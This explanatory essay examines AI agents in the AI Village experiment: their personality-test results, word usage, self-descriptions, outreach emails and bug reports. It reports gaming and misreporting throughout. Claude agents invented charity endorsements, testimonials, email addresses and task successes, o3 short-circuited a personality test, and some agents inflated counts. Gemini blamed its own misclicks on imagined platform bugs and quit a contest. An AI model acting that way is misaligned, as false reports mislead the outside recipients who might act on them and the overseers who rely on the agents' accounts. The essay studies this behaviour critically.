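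The editors' notes make the episode much less dramatic. In them, the editors conclude that the password manager was not at fault, attribute most of the bugs to misplaced clicks and wrongly filled fields, and mention the help desk's reply. Gemini had its first Printful shop up 13 days before the end and uploaded the shirt with five days to spare, so there was no last-minute race. In the final stretch it was trying to open a second shop on another platform, Redbubble, and that attempt apparently failed.

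These errors differ from those of Opus and Sonnet because they made Gemini look less successful than it was, with a later start and a narrower escape. They also made for a better story, in which the failures were not Gemini's fault. Gemini also wrote that it had been "stunned" to learn of its four sales because it had thought its shop was "a ghost town". The modesty of this account could lead readers to trust it more than they should.

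Halfway through, Gemini reports Zak's diagnosis without protest, writing that its own misclicks had caused the trouble and calling the experience humbling but necessary. But it doesn't use this explanation to revise the rest of its story. It still attributes the earlier disabling of the Publish button to a bug, and says that after the repair it moved to Redbubble because of "more bugs on other platforms". It ends by suggesting it might donate its $22 profit to a project for browser stability. This may be a joke, but Gemini is still treating the browser as the culprit.

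### Whether closing the chat mattered

Tekofsky dates the breakdown to the moment when staff closed the chat to people. The editors of Gemini's story explain that staff limited the chat to agents only during the contest, to see what strategies the agents would come up with without advice. The closure began after 30 June, when viewers were still helping Opus, and ended by 16 July, when Binksmith announced that the chat was open again. Gemini wrote its plea during this closure and published it in July. The permanent closure came later, and Binksmith's dates for the open chat, April to August 2025, leave out the temporary one.

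So the order of events is consistent with Tekofsky's reading, and Gemini's complaint of isolation was partly true, because the viewers who used to answer it no longer could. But in the passages Carrigan quotes, Gemini blames only the machine. The other three agents lost contact with viewers on the same day and did not break down. Gemini had also struggled with its browser in June, when anyone could write to it.

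A narrower effect is more plausible. Viewers were good at spotting simple mistakes, and for part of July none were there to do it. On 17 July, a day after the chat reopened, Gemini again reported "critical" problems to the help desk, this time because Printful's "Continue" button would not respond. paleink, who had sorted out Opus's shop name, worked out that the cause was Gemini trying to sell its shirts for less than Printful charged to make them.

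## Personality tests, word counts and self-portraits

On 22 September 2025, two months after the merchandise contest, Binksmith gave the agents a lighter goal: spend the week taking personality tests. Agents from different developers had to answer similar questions about themselves. Binksmith also warned them that most of their supposed bugs were misclicks and asked them to stop writing documents about bugs.

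### How the agents answered

The agents mainly took Big Five and Myers-Briggs tests. The Big Five, which academic psychologists use, scores a person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Myers-Briggs sorts people into 16 types with four-letter names, such as ENFJ for extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging. Myers-Briggs is popular with companies, but *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression* (2025), a paper on giving AI agents personalities, describes it as pseudoscientific. The results below come from AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!*, another summary by a Claude model.

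| Agent | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ENFJ; conscientiousness 89%, agreeableness 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | ENFJ on several tests, one with 375 questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ENTJ ("thinking" instead of "feeling") |
| GPT-5 | Extraversion in the 4th percentile, emotional stability in the 99th |
| o3 | A "baseline profile" made of neutral answers |
| Grok 4 | Very little; it spent days failing to type web addresses |

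o3 chose "Neutral" for every question, and wrote snippets of JavaScript to select the answers automatically. On a 181-question test called AMBI, it skipped the questions altogether. It pasted in the address of a results page ending in 181 threes, the code for neutral, and the results appeared immediately. Village staff later called this cheating. The label "baseline profile" suggests that o3 was not trying to pass the result off as a description of itself, unlike its claims about the phone and the budget. But an agent that had spent the summer insisting on its own leadership came out of the tests with no personality at all.

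In an early 2026 interview, Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky described three ways the agents took the tests. The Claudes decided in advance what personality they had, then picked answers to produce it. The OpenAI models rushed through with neutral answers. In her view, only Gemini 2.5 Pro consulted its memory and answered from it. Her account of the OpenAI models fits o3 better than GPT-5, which could hardly have reached the 99th percentile for emotional stability by answering "Neutral" throughout.

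Tekofsky's explanation for the Claudes' approach is that models know these tests from their training, including which answers lead to which result. If she is right, the Claudes' agreement with one another and across tests proves little. When the interviewer asked which personality they had chosen, Tekofsky remembered only that it was "a very nice personality". Sonnet noticed on the second day that it and Opus 4.1 were both ENFJs, and compiled everyone's results in a shared document. Opus knew what result to expect when it finished its 375 questions on the last day and came out as an ENFJ again.

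The Claudes' conscientiousness scores matched only part of their behavior. They were diligent, completing five to seven tests each while other agents gave up or took shortcuts. But conscientiousness also includes care, and they were much less careful. The following month they emailed charities about a benefits tool, and Tekofsky found that most of these emails contained errors and that the agents had made up most of the addresses.

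Gemini's answers came closer to its behaviour. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), report that it agreed with the statement "I often resent it when I see people doing a slack job", and that this surprised nobody. In October, during the poverty goal, it appointed itself coordinator, told another agent "Your goal is countermanded", and ordered a teammate to take responsibility for a document and fix it. Some of Gemini's later behaviour was thus consistent with its answer, but Kozobarich and Horwitz had picked that answer from a week's worth because it fit the Gemini they knew.

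Gemini's notes recorded its own misclicks as bugs, so an honest answer based on them could only repeat what Gemini already believed about itself. When asked about order and chaos, Gemini reasoned, in Tekofsky's paraphrase, that it liked a tidy computer but sometimes had bugs, and so was not always organised.

### Whether the scores mean anything

Researchers have tried to establish whether such questionnaires measure anything stable in language models. *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (Cambridge Judge Business School, December 2025) announced a study in which a University of Cambridge team gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 questions and one shorter. The team checked whether scores for the same trait matched across the two questionnaires, so that a model's extraversion score on one, for example, was closer to its extraversion score on the other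 than to its score for any other trait. It also checked whether the scores were related to how the models behaved in other tasks.

The team concluded that researchers can reliably test a chatbot's personality under these conditions, but the Village met few of them. According to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, earlier studies skewed their results by giving a model the whole questionnaire at once, because each answer then built on the previous one. The Village agents took the tests on ordinary websites, with their recent actions and thoughts in every prompt, so they could easily make each answer consistent with the last. They also saw one another's results in the chat.

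The team also found that models reliably change the personality they mimic depending on the user. A researcher quoted in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* warned against "blindly trusting survey instruments" that psychologists developed for people.

*Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression* supports the same conclusion. It tested agents on the Big Five and Myers-Briggs after giving them a personality in their instructions. They expressed the assigned personality consistently, though their answers to single questions varied more than their overall scores. A consistent result may therefore show only that a model keeps to a description well. In the Village, that description could come from training or from the agent's memory, and either would be enough to make a Claude test as an ENFJ repeatedly. The variation in single answers is also a reason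 to give Gemini's remark about slack colleagues less weight than its overall result.

The agents ran into the same problem in late January 2026, when they had to build a quiz that told people which Village agent they resembled. Each agent described itself as a list of scores on several traits. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared the lists and found an average similarity above 0.96, where 1 means a perfect match. AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!* explains that all the scores were positive, which made the lists hard to tell apart mathematically. The agents then gave themselves negative scores on some traits, and the average fell to 0.33 by the end of the day.

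Some of the new scores had a basis in behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself a negative score for verification to reflect its "fast iteration", and Tekofsky independently describes Haiku as always in a hurry and worried about time limits. Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a negative score for risk because it considered itself "stability-first". Kozobarich and Horwitz had noticed that the agent treated ordinary tasks as military operations and called deleting text a "scorched earth" tactic. The agents' initial lists may have made them look too similar, but they changed the lists because the quiz would not work otherwise. Only three or four outsiders took the quiz. One was pleased to be matched with Claude Opus 4.5, but had said they knew that agent best.

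### Counting words in the chat

Counting the words agents used avoids some of these problems, because the agents weren't answering questions about themselves. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky analysed the chat messages of the 12 agents that took part in the first 24 weeks, to September 2025. She measured cheerfulness with VADER, a list that rates words as positive or negative. Most of what the agents wrote was neutral. GPT-4o and o1 were the most positive, and Grok 4 was the least. Every agent scored below 6% for negative sentiment, with Grok 4 the highest and GPT-4o the lowest.

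Tekofsky also used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions. Words for anticipation and trust were common, words for joy were rare, and words for disgust were almost absent. She later remarked that the agents hardly ever expressed surprise either. When she asked agents with empty memories to surprise one another, they built random number generators.

These averages miss much of how the agents differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's negative score was barely above o3's and below Claude Opus 4.1's, even though Gemini had published a plea for help. Its negativity peaked around 15 July, at the end of the merchandise contest, and Tekofsky connects this peak with the plea. But Gemini had posted the plea six days earlier on Telegraph, so its words were not in the chat she counted.

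Tekofsky measured vocabulary by dividing the number of different words an agent used by its total number of words. This ratio falls as an agent writes more, because it repeats words, and 11 of the agents lay close to one curve. o3 was well above it. She connects o3's rich vocabulary with its wins in the Village's debates and in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. File names and codes, which o3 posted often, could explain part of its high ratio, unless she removed them before counting.

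She called GPT-5 the most formal agent because it wrote the longest sentences on average, used no contractions and used the least slang and filler. Claude Opus 4 wrote the shortest sentences. The OpenAI models differed in style, since GPT-4o used contractions freely while o4-mini, o1 and o3 used the most slang.

Tekofsky was struck that OpenAI models led on cheerfulness, vocabulary and formality, while the Claudes got more done. She calculated that, because six of the 12 models came from OpenAI, OpenAI models would lead on all three measures by chance about one time in eight. That figure is probably too low, because she had more than three measures to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the simplest measures, total words and messages.

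Tekofsky does not treat message volume as a sign of personality. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 sent the most messages per hour, but she attributes this mostly to scaffolding and to how fast each developer's servers responded.

Later figures support her, because they differ as much within one model family as between families. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1* reports that the agent sent 26 messages an hour in the autumn of 2025. For 2026, AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports one an hour for that agent, and its *Claude Opus 4.8* reports nine. From July, Opus 4.8's assignment was to help all the other agents reach their goals, while Opus 4.7 had to find players for a game it had built and declined most invitations to collaborate. GPT-5, which joined on the same day as Opus 4.1, averaged four messages an hour. This seems to support its low extraversion score, but slow responses would also have produced a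 low rate.

Word choice is harder to explain by speed. An example program on the Village dataset card shows that Claude agents have used "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all non-Claude agents combined. AI Digest compares totals without adjusting for how much each group wrote. But the non-Claude agents include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had sent 43,181 messages by November 2026, so volume alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

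The habit also appears in the questionnaires on the agents' profiles. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 used "genuinely" nine times between them. GPT-5.4 used it twice, once when repeating a question's wording, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not use it at all. People often use the word to stress that they mean what they say, so the Claudes' frequent use of it makes them sound more sincere, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that their reports are accurate.

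### Animals and avatars

In the early summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a bestiary of the Village that portrayed agents as animals, including itself as an "Owl in a Library at Closing Time". According to AI Village, other agents, especially the Claudes, then began playfully calling themselves by their animal's name or emoji. Opus 4.7 signed itself as the Owl and later named its number puzzle Owlet.

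Claude Opus 4.6 became "the Garden Spider" during a period when agents could choose their own goals. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* mentions that the agent wrote its own bestiaries, so it may have picked the animal itself. GPT-5's memory from November 2026, in AI Digest's *GPT-5*, gives its codename as "Prank Owl". "Prank" matches its July assignment to be the village prankster, but it is unclear whether "Owl" comes from the bestiary.

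Opus 4.7 mass-produced work, which doesn't fit the quiet, bookish agent that the owl suggests. It recorded 32,700 completed Sudoku puzzles in one day and wrote 1,039 essays about numbers on another. When Binksmith objected to the Sudoku total, Opus agreed that it was "almost pure volume gaming". The owl is a better fit for Opus's long, frank corrections of its own mistakes, which included a post titled "Third Retraction In Four Days".

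Each profile also has a portrait that the agent drew of itself and explained. Opus 4.7 drew a teacup with an unfurling leaf and steam in the shape of a question mark. The agent had been the Owl for months when the worksheet was recorded, but its answers don't mention owls, and GPT-5's don't mention pranks. So staff probably did put the questions to fresh copies, whose answers show how each model describes itself without a history in the Village.

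Staff asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions in a direct conversation outside the Village, where it probably didn't have its memory. It called itself "an architect of ideas", drew a glowing network and didn't mention bugs. In the personality tests a year earlier, when it had its notes, it had included bugs among its own traits.

The portraits differ somewhat by family. The Claudes tended to draw their doubts. Opus 4.6 chose a bismuth crystal and compared its shimmer to something that might be real experience or "very convincing light effects", and Opus 4.8 drew a face with a visible seam down the middle. The Geminis drew their processing power. In AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the agent said its overlapping circles represented its large context window, and in *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, two wings collide in a white-hot spark to represent speed. The GPTs described things they liked to make. GPT-5 wanted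 to build "small, useful, slightly strange things", and in AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, the agent called itself a "practical magpie".

Their tastes, by contrast, overlapped a good deal. Of the six agents mentioned here whose full lists are public, four said they would live in Lisbon and four chose *Outer Wilds* as their favourite video game. Both groups included Claudes and GPTs. Opus 4.7 wrote that every version of it picked the same university subject, cognitive science. Opus 4.6 picked philosophy and Opus 4.8 picked linguistics. GPT-5 came closest to agreeing with Opus 4.7.

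The agents' descriptions of how they worked were often wrong. GPT-5 said it "sketches first and tidies later", but in the Village it backed up even small tasks with screenshots and file hashes until Binksmith intervened. It admitted that its "evidence discipline" had become overbearing. Gemini 2.5 Pro called itself "more deliberate than hasty", but according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, in November 2026 it checked three of the twelve items in a teammate's submission and then approved it. Opus 4.6 said it preferred making "something small and real" to planning something grand, but its Liminal Archive grew to 44,363 chambers.

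GPT-5.4 did better when the worksheet asked what it was like to be itself. It wrote that the uncomfortable part was not knowing whether it was helping or "just producing polished noise". Its profile describes unusually careful checking, but also hundreds of nearly identical status updates and days spent polishing a video that it never uploaded.

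## What the Claude agents told people about their work and themselves

The emails agents sent in the autumn of 2025 could do more harm than a worksheet on which an agent described its habits wrongly, because they went to people outside the Village who might act on them. Over two weeks, four Claude agents (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky reports that most of them contained errors or made-up claims. The Claudes had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

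### Two refusals become an endorsement

The charity emails were part of the October goal of reducing global poverty. Opus 4.1 had built a web tool that checked which benefits a person could claim, and all four Claudes emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International, which works against hunger and poverty, answered. One representative replied to Opus 4.1 and another to Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the agents down.

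Opus 4.1 understood Heifer's reply as a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as proof that the charity had read and reviewed the tool. The reply didn't show that, because Heifer had only explained that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. Its message mentioned the refusal, so the other agents could have noticed the inconsistency. Instead, they repeated the claim that Heifer had validated the tool, and that claim grew over tens of emails.

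| Agent | What it told other charities about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested its loading speed; a senior director had tried it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were about to |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had adopted it and seen its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally" |

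o3 did test the loading speed, but Sonnet 4.5 credited the test to Heifer in an email to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. The detail about addiction recovery came from Sonnet 3.7, which Tekofsky had until then considered the most truthful agent in the Village.

Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling of the four because it had correctly understood the rejection it received. Its first emails combined that rejection with Sonnet's "social proof", and later ones claimed that Heifer was rolling out the tool worldwide. When Tekofsky looked at its memory, she found both Sonnet's claim and Opus's own note of the rejection, with nothing to reconcile them. The scaffolding puts the whole memory into every prompt, so the rejection was in Opus's prompt each time it wrote. Forgetting therefore can't explain Opus's claims, though it may explain how o3 came to believe in its own placeholders.

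Tekofsky calls it doublethink, meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing, but the term describes the behaviour without explaining it. The early emails allow a more charitable reading. Opus knew that two people at Heifer had replied, and it may have thought that one had refused and the other had approved, as Sonnet claimed. But neither reply mentioned a global rollout, so that part was invented.

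### The puzzle game and the trouble with counting

From 3 to 14 November the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents built *Connections Daily*, a copy of a *New York Times* game in which players sort words into groups, and promoted it to games journalists and podcast hosts. Most of the Claudes wrote accurate emails at first, but Tekofsky found that they started making things up after about five to ten, this time without a misread reply to prompt it.

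Sonnet 4.5 immediately told the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had been a follower "for years", though the Village was only seven months old. Haiku wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 invented player testimonials and figures for how many people played. In its chain of thought, it gave the figures a purpose in the email, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", but no source.

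Haiku's claim may have had a faint basis. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, which a Claude model wrote while the goal was still running, reports that the agents sent more than 120 emails and had a click-through rate of 29% from healthcare organisations. That rate is hard to reconcile with the invented addresses, and mail filters can register clicks by opening links automatically. Even if the rate is right, clicking a link is very different from deploying a game nationwide. The same summary describes the number of visitors as modest.

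The other agents wrote far less. GPT-5 sent seven emails, which contained the Heifer claim and other invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all accurate. o3 sent none, and Tekofsky guesses that it would not have been very truthful if it had.

Gemini may look more honest than the Claudes only because it stopped after seven emails, while the Claudes sent about 75 each on average. If the Claudes started making things up in the puzzle emails somewhere between the fifth and the tenth, Gemini stopped around the point where they began to go wrong, and nobody knows whether it would have done the same had it sent more. GPT-5's record is easier to judge because it was already making things up in its first seven emails, though it could have copied the Heifer claim from the chat. Asked whether the Claudes were worse, Tekofsky's own answer is "Maybe".

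A fair test would have every agent write the same number of emails and then compare Gemini's tenth with Opus's tenth. The Village is no longer a good place to run this test because staff later stopped the agents from writing to strangers without approval. Volume still matters to the recipients, though. The Claudes were the most willing to continue their outreach, so they sent strangers far more false statements than any other family did.

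### Reporting on games and benchmarks

The Claudes also exaggerated when reporting to the Village itself. During the benchmark goal of July and August 2025, the agents tried out their own test tasks, and Opus 4 rushed through the list. Tekofsky describes it writing descriptions of documents instead of doing the work, and building web pages whose buttons did nothing. On one task it made a perfunctory attempt at testing, gave up, and reported success along with several extra features that did not exist. Sonnet 3.7 claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot.

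Opus 4.1 arrived in time for the next goal, a contest to complete as many games as possible. It claimed to be winning at Mahjongg Solitaire, in which the player clears tiles by matching pairs, but it never matched a pair. The Claude model that wrote the life story on AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.1 accepted the claim, calling it "the only agent to complete a Mahjongg Solitaire game" and joking that it mentioned this about seventeen times. The chat message that accompanies the story mainly shows that the game had loaded with 144 tiles.

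The same profile repeats Opus's claim that thirteen Sudoku puzzles in a row, and then five more on another site, were unsolvable. It is much more likely that Opus misread the grids than that two sites published eighteen broken puzzles. An agent could be accurate about its work in one goal and not in another. Sonnet 3.7 had boasted about its robot code, but in the games contest it recognised when it was making no progress. Opus 4, however, inflated its order count in the merchandise contest and later its benchmark results.

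The other model families offer little basis for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro also overrated its work, for example when it approved a poor image as the design for a "virtual stage", but was more likely to get discouraged and stop. GPT-5 missed the benchmark goal and was truthful about its games as far as staff could tell. o3 spent most of both goals on its spreadsheets and had few results of its own to exaggerate. The Claudes had more opportunities to over-report because they attempted more of the assigned tasks.

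### The chess engine and the saboteur

Some of the Claudes' conduct points the other way. Village staff report that in a chess tournament the agents organised among themselves, only the Claudes refused to let Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, play for them. In 2026 staff also wrote that they had not yet caught a Claude cheating, although the Claudes tended to obsess over any method that seemed a legitimate way to raise a score.

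The tournament was probably the one held from 15 to 19 December 2025. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* shows how hard the agents found it to play at all. Opus 4.5 made no moves in 28 consecutive sessions because it could not operate the website. It then switched to typed commands and finished with 91 moves. GPT-5 never managed to log in, and Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew on the last day, so "only the Claudes" refers to a small field. It is unclear whether using Stockfish would have broken a rule. The chess site, Lichess, bans computer assistance, but Binksmith had told the agents that they could play as long as they only played each other.

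If the Claudes thought the engine was against the spirit of a contest between agents, their refusal is evidence that they had some scruples about how to win. It is weaker evidence about how they report results. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* says that Opus 4.5 lost about 165 games of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, and once logged a loss as a win. That was more likely carelessness than cheating, but it would have misled anyone who relied on the log.

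The second refusal came in a game in March 2026. The agents were building a role-playing video game together while a secret saboteur tried to add references to eggs. The others could vote the saboteur off the team if they noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to be the saboteur, which staff had not expected.

Sonnet refused the part of saboteur for a practical reason. It realised that it might be caught, and that a vote against it would stop it from working on the game. This shows how much weight it gave to the building work, but shows little about its attitude to deception. Sonnet may have accepted the part later. According to AI Digest's profile of Sonnet 4.6, the other agents caught it as the saboteur on the game's final day, because of an "oval dome", and voted it out.

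Other Claudes played along. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.5 lied about its dice roll, and that Opus 4.6 hid eggs in the game's visual styling after the others immediately found all six it had hidden in text. Deceiving other players in a game that calls for it doesn't show that an agent is dishonest, so Sonnet's refusal is little evidence that it is honest.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and its readers

In November 2025 the Claudes began to write about themselves at length, because their goal from the 17th was to blog. Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November, while most of the Village was busy with the broken publishing workflow, and its first post, "Arriving Mid-Stream", was about joining at that point. It then answered comments and private messages from readers, when o3 and GPT-5 had stopped posting.

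One reader asked whether a chatbot trained to follow instructions might be too gullible for long tasks among other agents. He gave a recent example in which another reader had sent Opus two lines by the poet W. B. Yeats and told it that remembering them was vital, and Opus had saved them in its memory as critical. Opus called his comment incisive and replied to it on 27 November.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mistook the comment for one on its own blog. When it couldn't find it there, it said in the chat that this was the day's fourth "false completion", a task an agent wrongly believes it has done. Opus checked, misread Substack's comment page and concluded that it had hallucinated its reply. It posted a second reply and wrote a new article, "The Gullibility Problem", confessing to the hallucination. A reader pointed out that both replies were there. Meanwhile, Opus 4.1 had confused itself with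 Opus 4.5 and published its own answer to the same question.

Opus 4.5 was right at first, then deferred to another agent's confident mistake and confessed to hallucinating the reply. It corrected itself in the chat that day, but a year later the life story on AI Digest's profile still contained the false claim that Opus had hallucinated the reply.

Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in the spring of 2026. It believed it had made up a comment on a site called the Colony and issued a correction, then found the comment on the second page of the thread, according to AI Digest. In both cases the admission was false, so a Claude's confessions need checking as much as its boasts do, even though readers tend to trust a writer who admits faults.

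Opus 4.5 handled later corrections better. Its assignment in 2026 was to gain Substack subscribers, though it admitted that it had "genuinely forgotten" this until Binksmith reminded it in June. It went on to publish about 69 posts and many guest articles, most of them with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had no Substack login. Opus passed on GLM's replies to commenters and told them so unprompted, and AI Digest credits this openness for the real exchanges that followed. When a reader named Kira found seven errors in one article, Opus published a dated correction instead of quietly editing the text. The Claudes had little chance to make such corrections with the charities, since only one charity ever wrote back.

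Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote a guest text on Carrigan's blog, *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, for people who might set up their own villages. It advised them that "No unsolicited outreach" is a clearer instruction than "be respectful".

### On memory and feeling

Opus 4.1 made the boldest claims about its own nature. It left the Village on 28 November 2025 with a farewell post called "Day 241: Final Coordinates from the Edge of Consciousness". Its final memory, on AI Digest's profile, gave its philosophy as "We didn't become conscious. We became coordinators. Same thing." It noted that replies to the post had "validated" its thesis, the same word Sonnet 4.5 had used about Heifer. Five of the eight correspondents it listed were other agents in the Village. Its writing did affect some people, and one woman wrote that the agents had made her "feel less alone in a way I didn't know I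 needed".

Opus 4.1 was unreliable about simpler facts. Its memory lists 355 hours across 241 days, but it joined on Day 139, and AI Digest's counter shows 278 hours. On a website it made for itself, it advertised "196 days guiding the AI Village journey with ENFJ energy". Day 196 fell in October, less than two months after it arrived, so it had apparently mistaken the Village's age for its own.

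Later Claudes were more careful. In their worksheets, they often wrote about starting again without memories. Opus 4.6 compared it to waking up every few minutes with amnesia but "immediately fluent", and Sonnet 4.6 compared itself to one song that different orchestras play. Opus 4.8 expected to wake up as a continuation of itself that "remembers the summary but not the texture", which fairly describes how memory works in the Village.

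When the Claude agents described their feelings, they mostly reported something and then doubted the report. Opus 4.6 wrote that it enjoyed thinking, then immediately wondered whether it was "performing enjoyment because that's what's expected". It also suspected that it had polished some of its answers to seem more interesting. Opus 4.7 was uncomfortable when it caught itself performing an answer instead of finding one. In AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, the agent was more lighthearted, saying that "the name came before the self", so it had decided to grow into the name.

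The worksheet also asked what set each agent apart from other language models. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5.1 all answered that they were more willing to admit uncertainty. This trait therefore doesn't distinguish these Claude models from one another, and o3 claimed it too.

Opus 4.6 also built the Liminal Archive, a work on the theme of forgetting whose chambers describe events, conversations and the nature of memory. Opus came up with the idea itself and kept adding to it. Staff call the archive a memory palace, after the old technique of storing memories in imagined rooms, and compare it to a hall of mirrors because many of the memories in it are distorted or missing. Opus kept no note of where to find the archive, and when it later came across it, it wrote, "I have zero memory of making it", according to AI Digest.

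During one open-ended goal, Opus 4.5 produced 845,000 poetic fragments, up to 300,000 in a day, and announced each thousand with the word "continuing". In the course of this work it wrote, "Continuing is not what I do. Continuing is what I am." Its repeated use of the word in progress reports is a simpler explanation for the line than insight into a mind without a past.

### Whether newer Claudes still over-report

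The Claude agents of 2026 seldom invented customers. More often, they reported a real count under a misleading name. Opus 4.7 had to maximise the daily active users of its puzzle game, and it reported figures as daily active users. In November it admitted that it had only counted signals from the game's web page and had no way to tell one visitor from another. AI Digest quotes it as saying it had "never verified the word matched the measurement".

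Other counts measured very little. Opus 4.6 logged 28,200 Sudoku "completions" in a day, and Opus 4.5 ran 57,000 automated sums in a day, until Binksmith explained that they counted for nothing. Sonnet 4.6, whose goal was to improve animal welfare, wrote 122,729 web pages. On 10 July it correctly noted that the number of pages did not by itself help animals, but it kept writing them for months. After the goal ended, it said that it "genuinely" didn't know whether the pages had reached anyone.

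The Claude agents also still made some plainly false claims. Opus 4.6 prematurely said that all 28 items complied with a standard, then withdrew the statement. According to AI Digest, Opus 4.8 declared a piece of work "LIVE" and cited a commit (a saved change to the code) that had never existed, but later confessed. It also admitted that by the twelfth day it was helping only Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its assignment was to help all the other agents.

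For a paper on 17 months of Village logs, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to measure the gap between what agents said and what they did. It and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 independently rated agents' claims against the record of their commands. Across ten batches, they found no claim that the record contradicted. AI Digest reports their agreement as about 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

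This is encouraging, but both raters were agents in the Village, and the method suits claims such as "I ran the test". A command log can't show whether Heifer liked a tool. Opus 4.7's user figures would probably have passed the check, because the signals it counted were real. Fable also found that the agents had gradually moved from clicking on screens to typing commands. Commands return exact text, while clicks return a picture the agent has to interpret, so some of the newer Claudes' accuracy may come from better tools.

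The newer Claudes' emails are even harder to compare with those from 2025, because staff now read messages to strangers before they are sent. In public posts, the newer Claudes do at least introduce themselves plainly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for donations to Doctors Without Borders on a forum for bots in April 2026, it said in its greeting that it belonged to a group of AI agents run by AI Digest.

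## How the Gemini agents explained their mistakes

By autumn 2025, people had told Gemini 2.5 Pro at least twice that its computer worked. Zak had found in July that it was clicking in the wrong places, and in September Binksmith had warned all the agents that most of their supposed bugs were misclicks. Gemini kept reporting bugs in growing detail and named them. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who spent many hours watching the agent, call it the Village's self-appointed "Bug Czar".

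### Named bugs

The names for the problems included Schrodinger's Repository, the Seven Layers of Validation Hell and the Paperclip-Labyrinth. Gemini said they were all part of a "cascade of severe platform failures", in which the system's security barriers adapted to whatever it tried.

When an agent clicks beside a button and nothing happens, "the button did not respond" is a fair description of the screenshot. Naming the failure makes a single event seem like a lasting feature of the system. Gemini could store the name in its memory, blame the named problem for the next failure and warn other agents about it.

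Gemini also claimed that its environment was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than those of its peers. The agents had similar computers, though. The Gemini agents kept misclicking, so a count of failures might have supported Gemini's numbers, but it would not have shown that the computer caused the failures.

Gemini once led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz do not date that week, but it may fall within the nine days of debugging in November 2025, when the agents were supposed to be blogging. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), a post about one confusing day in the Village, reports that all the agents set up blogs but were less consistent about joining the wider blogosphere. Gemini published 17 posts during the blogging goal, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

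Gemini also attributed some mistakes to its own behavior. It sometimes posted near-identical "I will wait" messages hundreds of times and acknowledged that it was doing so. In one message that AI Digest quotes, it wrote that it was in a loop, that "the only way out is to act, not talk", and then that it would wait. After failing to break out of such a loop, it wrote that "the compulsion's subconscious nature is profound" and that the compulsion could turn its attempts at self-correction into the failure itself. Gemini was right to place the fault in its own behavior this time, but it described the compulsion much as it described the bugs, as a force it could do nothing about.

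### The December correction

On 9 December 2025, Day 252 of the Village, Binksmith told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this. It recorded the event in its memory as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote that the correction had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework". In its notes, it now described the named failures, and larger schemes called the Atlas of Friction and the Systemic Quarantine, as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

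All of that was accurate, and Gemini would read it in every later prompt, but it did not change much. In the passages that Kozobarich and Horwitz quote, Gemini gives up a theory but does not tell itself to check its coordinates the next time a click fails.

The next bug reports came ten days later, if the two observers are describing the chess tournament that ended on 19 December. On the last day, Gemini asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs" that stopped it from playing. Staff replied that, with so little time left, it could do its best with workarounds. Gemini called this "deeply disappointing", decided that quitting was the only logical move and became the tournament's historian. Time (2026) reports that it documented a "slow-motion train wreck" and was smug when other models stumbled. It compared itself to Cassandra, the priestess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

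Gemini was right that other agents were struggling. But Claude Opus 4.5 had got past its trouble with the chess site by switching to typed commands, the kind of workaround staff had recommended to Gemini.

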